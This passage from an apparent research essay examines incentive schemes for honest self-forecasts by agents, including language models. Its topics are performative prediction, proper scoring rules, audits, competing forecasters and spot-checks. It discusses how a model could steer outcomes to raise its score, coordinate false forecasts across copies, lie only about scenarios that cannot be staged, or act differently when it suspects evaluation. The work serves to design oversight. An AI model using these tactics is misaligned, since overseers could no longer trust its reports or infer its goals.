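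Economists also have to allow for people's interests shaping their forecasts of their own behaviour. In *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) asked participants how many typing jobs they would choose to do on later days, from 3 to 13, at various rates of pay. A large reward for accuracy would have let people who expected to be lazy forecast a high number to make themselves work, while a tiny reward might have led to careless answers. The researchers offered 20 pence if one randomly selected forecast out of 15 was within two jobs of the actual choice. About 87 per cent of the forecasts were that accurate.

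Payments for accuracy can also encourage harmful acts. If action A in the example were hiding a fault, the payment would have raised its probability from 62 to 72 per cent. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) describe the same danger in prediction markets, where people trade on future events. A company's internal market on whether a product launch will succeed may give employees a reason to sabotage it. Some scoring rules avoid this, but Shi and colleagues show that they require overpaying the forecasters.

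Using one copy of a language model to forecast and another to act removes the problem if only the forecasting copy has the score as an objective. If the acting copy has that objective too, it can predict the other copy's forecast, because it would make the same one, and the probability of A rises to 0.72 again.

### Forecasts that influence an outcome without controlling it

Asking people to predict what they will do can change what they do. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations, roughly enough to raise the probability of an act from 50 to 61 per cent. The effect was larger for socially desirable acts and for easy ones. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, an updated review, found smaller effects of 0.14 among students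 and 0.05 among everyone else.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, analyse what happens when a forecaster wants a high score and knows that its forecast influences the outcome. They call a forecast a fixed point if it is still accurate once announced. There may be several fixed points. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly based on the forecast. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each be accurate once published.

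When a forecast affects the act it predicts, the forecast with the highest expected score is generally not a fixed point, meaning one that matches the probability it produces. This holds for any proper scoring rule the observer uses. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives a formula for a simple case in which the forecast pulls the true probability part of the way towards itself. Suppose an act has a probability of 70 per cent, and a forecast moves it a quarter of the way. An honest forecast of 70 per cent leaves the probability unchanged and has an expected Brier score of −0.210, where higher is better. A forecast of 80 per cent raises the probability to 72.5 per cent and scores −0.205. The act has become more predictable, which improves the score by more than the error of 7.5 percentage points reduces it. For acts with probabilities below 50 per cent, the best-scoring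 forecast is too low instead of too high. Both errors reverse if extreme forecasts push the probability towards 50 per cent, as when supporters of a sure winner don't bother to vote.

For the Brier score and two outcomes, a bound by Oesterheld and colleagues implies that the error is at most the forecast's distance from 50 per cent multiplied by the strength of the forecast's influence. In the example, this maximum is 30 points times a quarter, or 7.5 points, which equals the actual error. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes. The Euclidean distance between the best forecast and the probabilities it produced averaged 0.10.

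When there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit, an observer can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like. But the stakes then vary enormously with the forecast. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, an expert is paid millions of dollars for accurate forecasts near two thirds and a few cents for accurate forecasts near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, so this remedy doesn't work for an agent with more than two possible actions.

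Chan proposes combining a flat fee with audits. The fee gives the agent no reason to prefer one forecast to another, and the expected penalty is lowest for an honest forecast. Adding audits to the Brier score is less effective. In the example, an expected penalty of half the squared error lowers the forecast from 80 to 75 per cent, and a penalty nine times as large lowers it to 71, but no finite penalty brings it to exactly 70. Audits work only if they are more likely to catch larger errors, so the auditor needs a way to find out the right probability. For many of a language model's actions, the auditor can do this by running the model repeatedly. Chan points out that it is less clear how to penalize an algorithm.

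Oesterheld and colleagues also consider forecasters that take the outcome probabilities as given when they choose a forecast. The forecast may change those probabilities, so the forecaster has to update it repeatedly. If the forecasts converge, the forecaster reaches a fixed point without trying to make the outcome more predictable. Developers could train a model this way, but Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, warns that the model might still learn to steer outcomes. For example, it might search for the forecast with the highest expected score, or start doing so once it is deployed and knows that its forecasts have effects.

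All this work aims for accurate forecasts, but accuracy is not enough to infer an agent's objective. The agent that forecast 72 per cent was at a fixed point, so its forecast was accurate, but the observer needs to know how the agent would have behaved if nobody had rewarded it for a forecast.

### Removing the reward for predictability

One of the two remedies that Boeken and colleagues propose would solve this problem in the example. They pay only for low bias, and not for low variance. Separating the two takes at least two runs of the same case under the same forecast. If the agent takes the action in a share s of n runs, the observer deducts

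(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The last term removes the part of the error due to chance, so the average deduction is exactly (p − f)². The agent can reduce this to zero by forecasting its existing probability of taking A, so it has no reason to change its behaviour. It takes A with probability 0.62, forecasts 0.62, and the observer infers the correct gap of 0.5.

This works only if an accurate forecast exists, which rules out agents such as Askell's Bob, who always defies the forecast. The runs must also be independent. An agent that could coordinate two runs might forecast 50 per cent and then take each action once. Its deduction would be −0.25, a bonus of 0.25, while an honest agent's deduction averages zero. Using separate conversations makes coordination harder, but copies of a model might still coordinate through a detail that differs between runs, such as the time of day.

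A different problem arises when forecasts determine which scenario takes place. Suppose a company asks a model to forecast its success rate in each of two jobs, then assigns it the job with the higher forecast. The model would succeed 50 per cent of the time in the first job and 25 per cent in the second. If it forecasts both rates accurately, it gets the first job and an average Brier score of −0.25. If it instead forecasts 20 per cent for the first job, it gets the second and a better average score of −0.19, because the outcome of the second job is easier to predict. The company never observes the model in the first job, so it cannot score the false forecast.

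Boeken and colleagues give a remedy for this case too. The company rewards the model for how well the job turns out and adds a small reward for accuracy. The accuracy reward must be smaller than the smallest difference in expected success between any two jobs, so that the model never gains by steering the company towards a worse job. The company must therefore know a lower limit on that difference and be able to measure success. The forecast must also affect the outcome only through the choice of job. Even then, the model has no strict incentive to be accurate about the jobs it doesn't get.

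The company could give it one by sometimes assigning a job at random and paying more for forecasts about jobs it rarely assigns. Hudson notes that the company must then be willing to take any option occasionally, however bad, and that if the chance of taking an option is very small, the method needs a very large amount of data.

Hudson's own solution is to make two or more forecasters compete. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others. If the company chooses a more predictable job, all their scores rise equally before the subtraction, so a forecaster can gain only by being more accurate than the others. Hudson proves that if the company believes the most favourable forecast for each job, it always chooses the best job, and all the forecasts for that job are honest. In experiments in a simple simulated environment, training on this objective prevented manipulation and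 could also remove manipulation that models had already learned.

The proof assumes that the forecasters know the true probabilities and aim only to raise their own scores. Copies of a model that share the objective of leading the observer to the same false conclusion could all give the same false forecast. Each would then score zero, just as if all were honest, so competition helps only if at least one of them puts a higher score ahead of misleading the observer.

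### Checking reports against behaviour

An observer can also test some of the answers. If 1 per cent of an agent's answers are false and the observer checks 100 at random, the chance of finding at least one false answer is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63.

Raising this to 95 per cent takes 299 checks. A few checks may still deter an agent that has much to lose. If the agent has given 10,000 answers and the observer checks 100, each lie has a 1 per cent chance of being discovered. A single lie is then worth telling only if the agent gains more from it than 1 per cent of the penalty for being caught.

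Each check takes many runs because the answers are probabilities. Suppose the agent reports a 5 per cent chance of hiding a fault when the true figure is 20 per cent. If an observer runs the scenario 20 times and flags the answer when the agent hides the fault at least three times, the observer will catch this lie 79 per cent of the time but will also flag 8 per cent of honest answers. With 100 runs and a threshold of 12, the observer will catch it 99 per cent of the time and flag only 0.4 per cent of honest answers. Checking 100 answers with 100 runs each takes 10,000 runs, and rarer acts need far more.

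The calculation also assumes that the observer can stage any scenario. An agent that knows which scenarios can't be staged can lie about those and answer truthfully about the rest, and then no number of checks will reveal a lie. The scenarios that can't be staged may be the ones the observer most wants to ask about, such as those in which the agent has powers that nobody has yet given it.

Finally, the agent has to act the same way in the test as it would outside it. According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), as summarised in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can now distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly. Such a model could act out its false forecasts whenever it suspected a test, and the checks would then seem to confirm them. An observer can reduce this risk by using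 situations from past ordinary use. A fresh copy of the model forecasts what it would do in each situation, and the observer compares the forecast with the record of what the model did. The model had no reason to act out a forecast that nobody had requested yet. However, this method covers only the kinds of situation that have already come up.

### Choices can be strategic too

An agent that knows someone is watching can also choose its actions to mislead them. Birmpas and colleagues' result covers algorithms that learn from an agent's responses as well as those that rely on the payoffs it reports. Observed behaviour is therefore not necessarily more reliable than a forecast, but an agent usually has to give something up to mislead through its actions.

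To find out which type of poacher they face, the ranger could patrol area 1 for 60 per cent of the time and see where the poacher attacks. Type A would normally attack area 1, for an average payoff of 0.6, and type B would attack area 2. To pass for type B, a type A poacher also has to attack area 2, for an average payoff of −0.2. This lowers the poacher's payoff by 0.8 per season while the ranger is learning, whereas just telling the ranger "I am type B" would not lower it at all. If the ranger is deceived, the poacher later gains 1 per season. After one season of observation, the poacher makes up the loss within a season. If the ranger observes for ten seasons and the poacher expects to attack for only five more, the poacher loses 8 and gains 5.

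A long record of choices that involve sacrifice is thus evidence about even a strategic agent's objectives, because the sacrifices limit how much it could be gaining from the pretence. The evidence is weaker if the agent is patient or the eventual gain is very large. It also depends on the choices having real consequences. If a model detects that it is in a simulation, where no real customer can lose money and no profit is at stake, it may sacrifice no more by acting out another objective than by describing one.
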